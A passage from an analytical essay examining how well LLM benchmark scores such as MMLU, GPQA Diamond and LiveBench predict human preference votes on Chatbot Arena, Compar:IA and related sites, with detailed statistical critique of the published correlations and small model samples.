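These add up to zero, as differences from an average always do. Anyone who knows the first three can work out the fourth, so there are only three free numbers. The next step in a Pearson correlation is to divide each difference by the square root of the sum of their squares, here 17.6. That gives

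−0.71, −0.18, 0.27, 0.62

which still add up to zero, apart from rounding. The researchers' chat models have different scores, but the same steps apply to every benchmark and every human category. To correlate two rows, we multiply their scaled numbers model by model and add the four products.

Let A be the table of scaled benchmark scores, with 160 rows and four columns, and B the table of scaled human scores, with 55 rows and four columns. The full table of correlations is then

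C = A Bᵀ

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. The rank of a table is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others. Every row of A adds up to zero, so its rank is at most 3, and the same goes for B. A product of two tables can't have a higher rank than either of them, so

rank(C) ≤ 3

The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. We would still get three non-zero singular values if we replaced every score with a random number.

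With Pearson correlations, four models can give at most three non-zero values, because subtracting the average removes one dimension. Schaeffer and colleagues put the maximum at four, one for each model, which makes three look like a discovery. Spearman correlations also have a limit of three, because they are Pearson correlations of ranks. Kendall correlations compare pairs of models, and four models make six pairs, so their limit is six. The researchers found four non-zero values with Kendall, so the number changes with the formula even when the data stay the same, and it can't be a count of abilities.

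The relative sizes of the singular values do carry information, because random scores would give three of similar size. The researchers instead describe one dominant pattern, shared by most benchmarks and human scores, which they call general ability. The data fit this reading, but the models differ mainly in size, so the same pattern could also be described as number of parameters.

Their map of individual tasks is less informative. It places language assistance and coding help near OpenBookQA and Kth Sentence, and the researchers suggest that all of these may rely on social reasoning and context. But each position on the map comes from just four scores, so many of the 215 benchmarks and human categories will be close together by chance.

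### Predicting one model from the other three

The study's last analysis tried to predict human scores from benchmark scores. The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one model, fits a formula to the other three and then predicts the hidden model's score. They did this four times for each human category, hiding a different model each time. The formula was a linear regression:

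human score = w₁ × benchmark₁ + w₂ × benchmark₂ + … + w₁₅₀ × benchmark₁₅₀

The regression has to estimate about 150 weights from only three models. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the three models perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the regression will predict well. Statisticians call such a regression overparameterised. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, it can still predict well if the rule for choosing among the perfect fits is sensible.

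The most common rule is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The prediction is then a weighted combination of the three visible models' human scores. The benchmark results only determine how much each score counts, based on how closely that model's results resemble the hidden model's. If the 34-billion model falls between the 13- and 70-billion models on most benchmarks, its predicted human score will tend to fall between theirs. When the hidden model is the smallest or largest of the four, the formula has to extrapolate beyond the three visible models.

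The researchers plotted predicted scores against actual ones and found most points close to the diagonal line that marks perfect prediction. But the plots combine many human categories, which can make a poor method look good. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the four models score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 on recipes, and 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 on code. Someone who guesses the largest model's score by averaging the other three gets 0.62 for recipes and 0.32 for code. Both guesses are only 0.04 too low and would sit near the diagonal, even though this method uses no benchmarks and doesn't account for larger models scoring higher.

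The regression should therefore be compared with a simpler method, and the obvious one is to predict human scores from parameter count. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted benchmark scores and human scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In this family, compute is roughly proportional to parameter count because all four models were trained on 2 trillion tokens. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether compute alone predicts human scores as well as 150 benchmarks do.

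The base models' MMLU scores give an idea of how well a prediction from parameter count alone might do. The table shows the predictions for each model when we hide its score and fit a straight line to the other three models' scores against the logarithm of parameter count.

| Hidden model | Actual MMLU accuracy | Accuracy predicted from size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.3% | 49.6% |
| 13 billion | 54.8% | 51.9% |
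| 34 billion | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| 70 billion | 68.9% | 71.0% |

The errors range from 0.3 to 4.3 points, while the scores span nearly 24. In this family, one number known before training can therefore be used to predict accuracy in a leave-one-out test, though the test did not cover preference.

It also limits what MMLU can add. Across the four base models, MMLU accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the logarithm of parameter count. If the chat models are similar, any human score that correlates at 0.95 with MMLU must correlate with size at somewhere between 0.90 and 0.98. The limits come from the formula

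r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

with r₁ = 0.95 and r₂ = 0.99. Four models cannot show which of two such similar predictors is better.

Touvron and colleagues grouped their tests of the base models into eight sets, and seven of them rank the four models in order of size. The exception is mathematics, where the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% and the 34-billion-parameter model 24.2%. If the 13-billion chat model also scores higher than the 34-billion one in mathematics, and raters preferred its answers to mathematics questions, the benchmark would have predicted a preference that parameter count did not. The study collected ratings in mathematics that could settle this.

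Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the regression, since the sample is small and the relationship may not be linear. They also decline to draw strong conclusions from the weights of individual benchmarks, and say that more models and more human ratings are needed. In the abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that benchmark scores "can accurately predict human evaluations across different model scales", offering a way to cut costly annotation "without sacrificing rigor". With a sample of only four models, their warnings are better supported than this claim.

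### What comparing one family holds constant

One advantage of using a single family is that the models have fewer differences besides size. The four models were trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, and they use the same tokenizer. They are also about the same age and come from the same company, with the same house style. When people prefer the 70-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, size is therefore the most likely reason.

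The four models differ in more than size. The two larger ones use a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and Meta trained them with a lower learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. These differences probably matter little compared with the tenfold range in size. Meta did not release the 34-billion-parameter model with the others because it had not had time for enough safety testing, so outsiders can repeat the study with only three of the four models.

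At one stage of post-training, Meta had the 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each prompt, used an automatic scorer to pick the best, and trained all the models on those answers. Touvron and colleagues describe this as passing the large model's abilities on to the smaller ones, and left the study of its effects for later work. Training on the same answers probably also gave the four models similar tone, length and layout. If so, raters saw fewer differences in style and had more reason to judge content, which would favour a high correlation with benchmarks.

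That makes the study a useful guide for a developer who wants to know whether users will prefer a larger model trained with the same recipe, but a poor one for choosing between two post-training recipes at a fixed model size. Post-training alone made Vicuna-13B far more popular with voters than LLaMA-13B, which is the same size.

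## Benchmark scores against public votes across many models

Voting sites rank models from dozens of developers, so they allow a broader test than the four Llama 2 models do. Researchers usually correlate a benchmark's published scores with the same models' ratings on Chatbot Arena or Compar:IA. This takes little work because the scores and ratings already exist, but the models that have both differ in size, age, house style and post-training all at once.

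### MMLU and GPQA in 2024

Two papers from 2024 reported very different correlations between MMLU scores and public votes. One of them, *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024), reported a rank correlation of 0.85 and a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between MMLU and Chatbot Arena. The paper covers 14 models, but its p-values for MMLU fit a sample of 12.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a Spearman correlation of only 0.56 between MMLU scores and public votes on nine models. The correlation was 0.37 for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, and −0.15 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's average of six benchmarks for open models.

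Chance alone could explain the gap between the two MMLU figures. The correlation of 0.85 on 12 models has an approximate 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.96, and the correlation of 0.56 on nine models has one of −0.16 to 0.89. In samples this small, a single unusual model can change the result substantially. If a benchmark and voters rank eight models identically, but a ninth comes first on the benchmark and last with voters, the Spearman correlation drops from 1 to 0.40. With 38 models, one such model would lower it only to 0.85.

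The two papers also chose their models differently, and their main samples have no model in common. Zhao and colleagues used nine models, the best or latest of the popular families in Chatbot Arena's top 30, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. Spangher and colleagues included several models from the same developer, such as three versions of Gemini 1.5, and ranged from the small Gemma 2 9B to OpenAI's o1-preview. A developer's large model tends to beat its small one both in votes and on benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues' sample allows only one of these easy comparisons, between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because no other developer has two models in it. Restricting the sample to the top 30 also narrows the range of ability.

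Zhao and colleagues later added six newer models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, and recalculated the correlations.

| Benchmark | Original nine models | With six newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | −0.15 | 0.33 |

MMLU was ahead of GPQA in the first comparison and behind it in the second, although both used the same questions and mostly the same models. Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges open-ended answers, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A developer choosing a benchmark from the first set of figures would have chosen differently a few months later.

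Some of these correlations must be based on fewer models than the table suggests. The Open LLM Leaderboard covered only open models, and three of the original nine are proprietary, so the figure of −0.15 comes from six models at most. Five models with one tie can produce the exact value in the paper, −15.39%. With nine models and no ties, a Spearman correlation is always a multiple of 1/60. The MMLU figure, 56.36%, isn't one, so either some models were tied or the number of models was not nine.

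The type of correlation can also decide which benchmark looks better. Spangher and colleagues combined several benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, into one score and reported that it matched Chatbot Arena better than MMLU did. Its Pearson correlation with Arena was higher than MMLU's (0.92 against 0.77), but its rank correlation was lower (0.69 against 0.85). Spangher and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions hardly resemble the way people use chat models, but argue that the strong correlation with votes makes this less of a problem. That argument is weaker if the type of correlation determines which score matches the votes better.

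Results from 2025 varied in the same way. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) had 13 models in common with Chatbot Arena. Across these models, the site's ratings correlated only weakly with scores on GPQA but strongly with scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several automatic tests of chat quality with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. Every test had a lower correlation than its creators had reported when they released it. Style control may explain part of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if creators publish the tests that happen to fit the models available at the time.

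### Compar:IA's votes in 2026

The largest recent comparison uses votes from Compar:IA, a site that France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works. Visitors don't need an account, but they must tick a box allowing reuse of their data. They vote as on Chatbot Arena, and afterwards the site also shows an estimate of how much electricity the models used.

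By February 2026 the site had 104 models, 29 of them proprietary, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. Schools and universities use it widely, which may be why science, technology and education make up 32% of its topic labels. Termignon and colleagues warn that the leaderboard depends on who visits the site and what they ask, and they describe its rankings as indicative.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models with at least 100 votes each. The voting site paired the models at random in 72% of these votes, and visitors chose the pair in 19%. The researchers took the same models' benchmark scores from an archive kept by Epoch AI. They matched only identical versions of a model, including the reasoning setting, and dropped any benchmark with fewer than ten matches.

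The table gives the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and Compar:IA's raw ranking, which is not adjusted for style. The intervals are approximate and use the Fisher transformation.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Choose among listed answers to hard science questions | 32 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nothing new; the index combines many benchmarks | 38 | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
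| FrontierMath | Work out answers to very hard mathematics problems | 13 | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Complete patterns in coloured grids | 10 | 0.54 | −0.14 to 0.87 |
| LiveBench | Mostly write short answers, code or edited text | 17 | 0.42 | −0.08 to 0.75 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 12 | 0.41 | −0.21 to 0.80 |
| Aider Polyglot | Edit code in several programming languages | 10 | 0.38 | −0.33 to 0.82 |

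Only GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions, is purely multiple-choice. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes some multiple-choice benchmarks among many others. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2, the two coding tests and most LiveBench tasks require the model to produce its own answer.

GPQA Diamond and the index have a clearly positive relationship with these votes, but there is too little evidence to tell whether the two coding tests and LiveBench do. The table does not support the conclusion that multiple-choice questions predict votes better than other kinds, because each row covers a different set of models and the lower five rows have no more than 17 each. Even the gap between GPQA Diamond and LiveBench would appear about one time in ten if their true correlations were equal.

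LiveBench did much better, with White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) reporting a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena when they introduced it. The benchmark has 18 tasks, such as fixing typos, solving logic puzzles and completing code, and a program marks every answer against a known solution. White and colleagues tested 40 models, with open ones ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and correlated the scores of those that were also on Chatbot Arena. A high correlation is easy to reach when models vary this much in size.

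The drop from 0.91 to 0.42 is hard to interpret because the voting site, the language, the models and probably the type of correlation all changed, and LiveBench's creators regularly replace its questions. People may have come to care less about what LiveBench measures, but the two figures aren't enough to conclude that.

Benchmarks may predict votes through a shared general ability, which Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to capture as a single factor. If GPQA Diamond were related to votes only through that ability, it should predict them no better than a good measure of the ability does. Its correlation with votes is 0.03 higher than the index's, a difference far too small to matter with these samples. The results are therefore consistent with this explanation, but also with several others.

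Release date is another factor. Compar:IA's models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5.3, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not adjust these correlations for date or size. The 0.75 correlation therefore reflects how well GPQA Diamond ranks a mix of old and new models. For two such models picked at random, the one with the higher GPQA Diamond score should also rank higher on Compar:IA about 78% of the time.

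### Comparing one voting site with another

The agreement between two sets of human votes gives a standard for judging a correlation of 0.75. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's raw ranking with Chatbot Arena's on 49 models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.79, with an approximate interval from 0.66 to 0.88. By the same reasoning as before, choosing the higher-ranked of two models on Chatbot Arena would give the one that does better on Compar:IA about 80% of the time, hardly more often than choosing by GPQA Diamond score.

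A benchmark could predict Compar:IA's votes better than Chatbot Arena's votes do, whose correlation with them is 0.79, slightly above GPQA Diamond's. A test that measured exactly what Compar:IA's visitors like would correlate almost perfectly with their votes, but only at about 0.79 with votes on Chatbot Arena. The limit on a benchmark's correlation comes from noise in Compar:IA's own ratings. The comparison used 127,092 votes, or about 2,200 per model on average, which gives a standard error of roughly one percentage point in a win rate, or seven rating points. Noise that small can change the order of models with similar ratings but probably accounts for little of the gap between 0.79 and 1.

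Most of the disagreement between the sites must then have other causes. Language is unlikely to be the main one, because using only Chatbot Arena's French votes left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78 on 40 models. However, French votes are a small part of Chatbot Arena's total and give noisier ratings. The sites also have different users, and a pupil who tries Compar:IA in class will ask different things from a programmer who visits Chatbot Arena to test a new model, even in the same language. A model with the same public name may also run with different hidden instructions or a different limit on reasoning at each site.

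The two correlations also come from different sets of models. Zilinskas and colleagues matched each list separately, so the correlation of 0.79 covers 49 models and the correlation of 0.75 covers 32. A fair comparison would use only models that have a GPQA Diamond score and a rating on both sites. Without one, we can't tell whether GPQA Diamond or Chatbot Arena better predicts French votes, though the difference is probably not large.

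High agreement between voting sites is also an imperfect standard for benchmarks. Voters on two sites can agree because they recognise good answers or because they like the same layout, and a benchmark that ignores layout would rightly miss agreement based on it. The figure of 0.79 is best read as a reference point for how closely one group of voters' ranking matches another's.

A benchmark's language matters more when models have been tuned for a particular language. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with votes from a Basque version of an arena. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, while Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. Some English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque tended to weaken its other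 languages. The best predictors included tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. GPQA Diamond, an English test, could still predict votes on Compar:IA, perhaps because French is a much better-resourced language than Basque.

### Models of the same size and age

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removed two of the main confounders. The study gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into a chat model. The agents chose their own training data and methods. Visitors to a research conference and to a website then compared the resulting models blind, as in Chatbot Arena.

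GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. A summary score based on 12 benchmarks measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own chat version, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.73. Neither size nor release date can explain these correlations, because all ten models share both. That makes the study better evidence than its small sample suggests, although the confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from 0.27 to 0.94. The ratings were also noisy, with 795 votes in all, about 145 per model.

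The ten models differed in how well their post-training had worked. The base model couldn't end its answers, so every agent first had to teach it to stop, and one agent quit after 12 hours. Poor post-training can lower both a model's benchmark score and its votes. The correlation may therefore mainly show that a benchmark can separate successful from unsuccessful post-training, which is easier than choosing between two polished versions. Not every benchmark predicted the votes, either. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, came eighth of ten with voters.

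### Leading models

Frontier developers need to compare models that are all recent and strong, and few studies isolate that case. Benchmarks and public votes can rank individual models very differently. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was fifth in the raw ranking and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was fifteenth. The Epoch Capabilities Index reverses that order, scoring Gemini 3.1 Pro at 154.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 140.3. One reversed pair is compatible with a correlation of 0.72, but anyone using the index to choose between these two would have picked the model that French voters liked less.

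*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to a test on leading models alone. In this study of European languages, models played games, such as describing a word without using certain related words, in 30 languages. For five recent models, the ranking in the English games had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with the Chatbot Arena ranking and 0.40 with the GPQA Diamond ranking.

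Both figures concern the games, so neither gives the correlation between GPQA Diamond and votes, but we can nearly work it out from the published results. In the English games, GPT-5.4 came first, followed by Claude Opus 4.8, Nemotron-3-Ultra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nemotron came 91st on Chatbot Arena, which very likely puts it last of the five there. Moving it from third to last reverses two of the ten pairs, which gives exactly the reported 0.60, so voters must have ranked the other four in the same order as in the games.

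GPQA Diamond also ranks Nemotron last, and differs from the vote order only in placing Claude Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.4. Nine of the ten pairs of models therefore agree, for a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Five models are too few to establish that the benchmark predicts votes. Of the 120 possible orders, five would agree with the votes at least this well and another five would disagree at least as strongly, which gives a two-sided p-value of 8%. Hakimov and colleagues call their own correlations descriptive.

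GPQA Diamond scores are also hard to compare among frontier models. The five models' developers reported scores between 87.0% and 93.6%, but they did not all test in the same way. At 90% accuracy, a score on 198 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.4 by 0.8 points, too little to show which of the two is better at science.

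## How the type of task changes the correlation

On Compar:IA, GPQA Diamond predicted votes better than the coding tests did, but each correlation came from a different set of models. To learn whether the type of task matters, researchers have to run several benchmarks on the same models and compare the scores with the same votes. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues did this in eight languages in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024).

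### Five benchmarks in eight languages

Thellmann and colleagues used DeepL, a machine translation service, to put five English benchmarks into 20 other European languages:

- MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects
- ARC, multiple-choice questions from school science
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description (one item describes a man drinking from a can beside a hole in the snow, and the possible endings include talking to the camera and swimming in shallow water)
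- TruthfulQA, questions on which many people believe something false
- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and the only one of the five without listed options.

Thellmann and colleagues tested 40 models and compared the scores of 17 of them with votes. All 17 are chat models that anyone can download, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Vicuna and Command R families. The votes came from a public August 2024 file of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles. They calculated separate ratings for each language and kept the eight languages in which the votes could distinguish at least half of the models' ranks. Those eight account for about 1.19 million votes, 87% of them in English.

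The table gives the Pearson correlation between few-shot accuracy and rating. The vote counts cover every model on the site, including many outside the 17.

| Language | Votes | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,035,743 | 0.737 | 0.722 | 0.671 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| German | 50,419 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.719 | 0.343 |
| Spanish | 31,278 | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
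| French | 28,819 | 0.814 | 0.772 | 0.723 | 0.722 | 0.360 |
| Portuguese | 16,959 | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.548 |
| Italian | 14,412 | 0.734 | 0.700 | 0.616 | 0.714 | 0.380 |
| Czech | 7,517 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Polish | 6,868 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.785 | 0.851 | 0.603 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

MMLU has the highest correlation in six languages and ARC in the other two, German and Czech. TruthfulQA has the lowest in all eight. HellaSwag is a good predictor in every language except English, where its correlation is only slightly higher than TruthfulQA's.

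The p-values in the paper make the weaker results look firmer than they are. For HellaSwag in English, the paper gives 0.042. A correlation of 0.430 across 17 models corresponds to

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) = 1.84

and this has a p-value of 0.042 only in a one-sided test, which counts positive correlations as evidence and ignores negative ones. The two-sided value is 0.085. The paper's confidence intervals all have an upper limit of exactly 1, which is also typical of one-sided tests. One can defend such a test, since few people would expect more accurate models to win fewer votes. But Schaeffer and colleagues did find negative correlations for safety, so the two-sided test is the more cautious choice.

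With 17 models, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Of the 40 correlations in the table, 37 pass the one-sided test and 32 pass the two-sided one. The eight that fail the two-sided test are GSM8K in Czech, HellaSwag in English, and TruthfulQA in every language but Polish and Portuguese. Every MMLU and ARC correlation passes. With Spearman correlations, 31 of the 40 pass, and MMLU in Czech no longer does.

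Two benchmarks' correlations can both differ significantly from zero without differing significantly from each other. MMLU's correlation is on average only 0.01 higher than ARC's, and ARC's Spearman correlation is slightly higher than MMLU's (0.73 against 0.70). The gap between MMLU and TruthfulQA is much larger. Average accuracy on those two benchmarks correlates at about 0.74 across the 17 models. If that also holds within French, a standard test for correlations that share a variable gives less than a one in a thousand probability that a gap as large as the French one (0.814 for MMLU against 0.360 for TruthfulQA) would arise by chance. The gap would still be significant if the two benchmarks correlated at only 0.3.

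Chance errors in the TruthfulQA scores cannot account for this. The models' average scores are closer together on TruthfulQA (46.6% to 60.5%) than on MMLU (37.0% to 77.1%), so chance errors can weaken the correlation more. But with 817 questions, they would lower a correlation of 0.76 only to about 0.71.

### Twenty-one benchmarks from public leaderboards

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of task in *MixEval*, but with less control over the models. They collected scores from public leaderboards, left out any that developers had reported themselves, and calculated Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena ratings from May 2024. The correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K, 0.58 for ARC-Easy (the easier part of ARC), 0.50 for MATH (competition problems), 0.37 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 0.28 for MBPP (writing short Python programs).

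Ten of the 13 benchmarks that Ni and colleagues classed as general had correlations above 0.5 with people's preferences, compared with one of the eight they classed as specialised. They concluded that a benchmark needs to cover a broad range of topics to match what people prefer. But these counts depend heavily on how the benchmarks are labelled and where the cut-off is set. The specialised group includes PIQA and SIQA, which test everyday reasoning about objects and people, while the general group includes HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which also test common sense. Ni and colleagues say that two of their general benchmarks, DROP and WinoGrande, cover fewer topics than many specialised ones. The cut-off also separates MATH, at 0.50, from ARC-Easy, at 0.58, though the difference is small.

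Each correlation also covers only the models that appear on both leaderboards. Ni and colleagues mark pairs with fewer than 15 models in common as having insufficient data, and they dropped GPQA for this reason. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.50 has an approximate 95% interval from zero to 0.81. Even the difference between BoolQ's 0.37 and GSM8K's 0.78 could be due to chance with a sample that small.

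The coding result is easier to interpret because MBPP had a correlation of 0.83 with HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, and noisy scores could not correlate that strongly. The two tests seem to measure the same skill reliably, but that skill correlated only weakly with overall popularity among the models on those leaderboards.

### Thirty models in five languages

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 2,024 papers that contain benchmarks in languages other than English. Its comparison with votes is much smaller, covering eight benchmarks, 30 open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Chatbot Arena ratings from December 2024 in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian.

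In the study, science and mathematics benchmarks correlated more strongly with human preferences than traditional language tasks did. Spearman correlations across the five languages ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 for MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, and from 0.74 to 0.82 for ARC. They ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 for XQuAD, in which a model answers a question from a passage, and from 0.23 to 0.59 for XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

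The rest of their results don't fit this division. HellaSwag contains no science, yet its correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 almost match ARC's. MMLU includes physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, but its correlations were only 0.30 to 0.47. *From Benchmarks to Skills* found a strong correlation for question answering. Across its 13 models, HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, matched Chatbot Arena better than any other task, with a correlation of about 0.97. That figure overstates the relationship, because it is the highest of many and comes from only 13 models. Still, a single skill could hardly be unrelated to votes in one study and almost perfectly correlated with them in another, so the label "question answering" covers tasks that are too different to group together.

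Thellmann et al. and Wu et al. both used French, German and Spanish votes, so we can compare their Spearman correlations directly. In each cell, the first figure is for the 17 models in Thellmann et al. and the second is for the 30 in Wu et al.

| Benchmark | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| HellaSwag | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
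| GSM8K / MGSM | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| MMLU | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.35 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The two studies found closely matching correlations for ARC and HellaSwag. They rank MMLU and TruthfulQA in reverse order, and the best predictor in one study is the worst of these five benchmarks in the other.

The date of the votes does not explain the fall in MMLU's correlation. For the eleven models that appear in both studies, the Spearman correlation between MMLU accuracy from Thellmann and colleagues and French ratings from Wu and colleagues is 0.83, so MMLU still predicted the later votes on those models. The accuracy figures are averages for Romance languages, since the paper doesn't print French scores for each model. The low correlation must come from the other 19 models or from the way Wu's team ran the test.

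The other 19 include several small models that people liked more than their size would suggest. French voters rated Gemma 2 2B 59 points above Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters. They rated Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built for use in many languages, 96 points above Phi-3-medium. On MMLU in Romance languages, Phi-3-medium scored 70.2%, level with Gemma 2 27B, but French voters rated it 120 points lower. A sample with more such cases would show a lower correlation for MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, however, Phi-3-medium scored well below Gemma 2 27B, which matches the voters' ranking.

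TruthfulQA's low correlation in the first study seems to depend on very few models. Among the 11 shared models, Mistral 7B v0.2 ranks first on TruthfulQA in Romance languages but tenth in French votes. Removing it raises the correlation between TruthfulQA and votes from 0.43 to 0.78. Mixtral, also made by Mistral, had the highest TruthfulQA score of Thellmann's 17 models in these languages. Wu's larger sample contains only two Mistral models, so they affect its correlation less. The weak correlation between truthfulness and votes may therefore be largely specific to Mistral's models in 2024.

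### Knowledge against reasoning

These studies do not settle whether tests of knowledge or tests of reasoning predict votes better. Thellmann and colleagues found that MMLU correlated with votes more strongly than GSM8K did in all eight of their languages, while Wu and colleagues found that translated mathematics problems correlated much more strongly than MMLU in all five of theirs. Ni and colleagues also found a high correlation for GSM8K.

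Harder reasoning tests give even less consistent results. Scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, were only weakly related to votes in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, but correlated well with preferences on Compar:IA and in the experiment by Huang and colleagues with ten models built from one base model. In that experiment, the correlation was 0.75 for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, but 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT, which are both mathematics contests.

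With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so neither contest's correlation is significantly different from zero. The contests also have only 30 and 33 problems. A model that solves half of 30 problems has a standard error of nine percentage points, which is enough to change the order of models built from the same base model. FrontierMath is even harder than the contests, but it had a much higher correlation with voters' preferences on Compar:IA. It is therefore too early to conclude that voters dislike skill at advanced mathematics or are indifferent to it.

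ARC is the most consistent predictor across the two multilingual studies, and it requires both knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model might have to recall how evaporation works and apply it to a puddle. Most benchmarks mix the two, so dividing them into "knowledge" and "reasoning" probably cannot explain much of why some predict preferences better than others.

### Coding tests and votes on code

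One would expect a coding benchmark to predict votes on code better than votes on everything. *BigCodeArena* (2025) provides votes on code for such a comparison. On its voting site, people ask for a program and can see both models' code run before they choose. The site's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a set of automatically marked Python tasks, and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions.

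The paper's explanation is that BigCodeBench covers only Python, while visitors ask for many kinds of software. Votes from WebDev Arena, where people judge websites built with one framework, support this. Its ranking correlated at only 0.50 with BigCodeArena's overall ranking, but at 0.68 with BigCodeArena's ranking for web pages. When two groups of people judged different kinds of program, they therefore disagreed about as much as people and an automatic test do. Part of a coding benchmark's low correlation comes from its choice of tasks, and would remain even if its marking matched human judgement perfectly.

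The coding test SciCode, which breaks 65 scientific problems into 288 programming steps, had a correlation of 0.82 with the general votes in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.41 on Compar:IA. Both samples were small. The ten models in the experiment had uneven post-training, which probably affected their code and their conversation alike. Compar:IA's models come from different companies, some of which put more effort into coding than others, which probably makes a specialised benchmark a weaker guide to their general popularity.

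### Similarity to what people ask

A benchmark can predict votes well even when few real requests resemble it. Wu and colleagues had a language model sort requests by type of task, using 10,000 requests in each of six languages from Chatbot Arena and a second collection of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests, but none of their eight benchmarks includes one. Mathematics made up only 3% to 7%, yet MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, was their best predictor of votes in three of five languages and a close second in Spanish.

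Ni and colleagues reached a similar result by mapping the topics of benchmark questions and comparing them with questions from the web. BoolQ was among the closest matches because its questions came from Google searches, while GSM8K covered a small part of the map. But BoolQ's correlation with votes was less than half of GSM8K's.

In the same paper, Ni and colleagues found that when they kept only the benchmark questions most similar to web queries, the correlation with votes rose for each of the ten largest benchmarks in their collection, especially BoolQ and a few others. However, they scored these questions with their own method, so similarity was probably not the only thing that changed. Similarity may help, but GSM8K shows that a benchmark can correlate strongly with votes without it, perhaps because its scores reflect a model's general ability.

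### Difficulty and saturation

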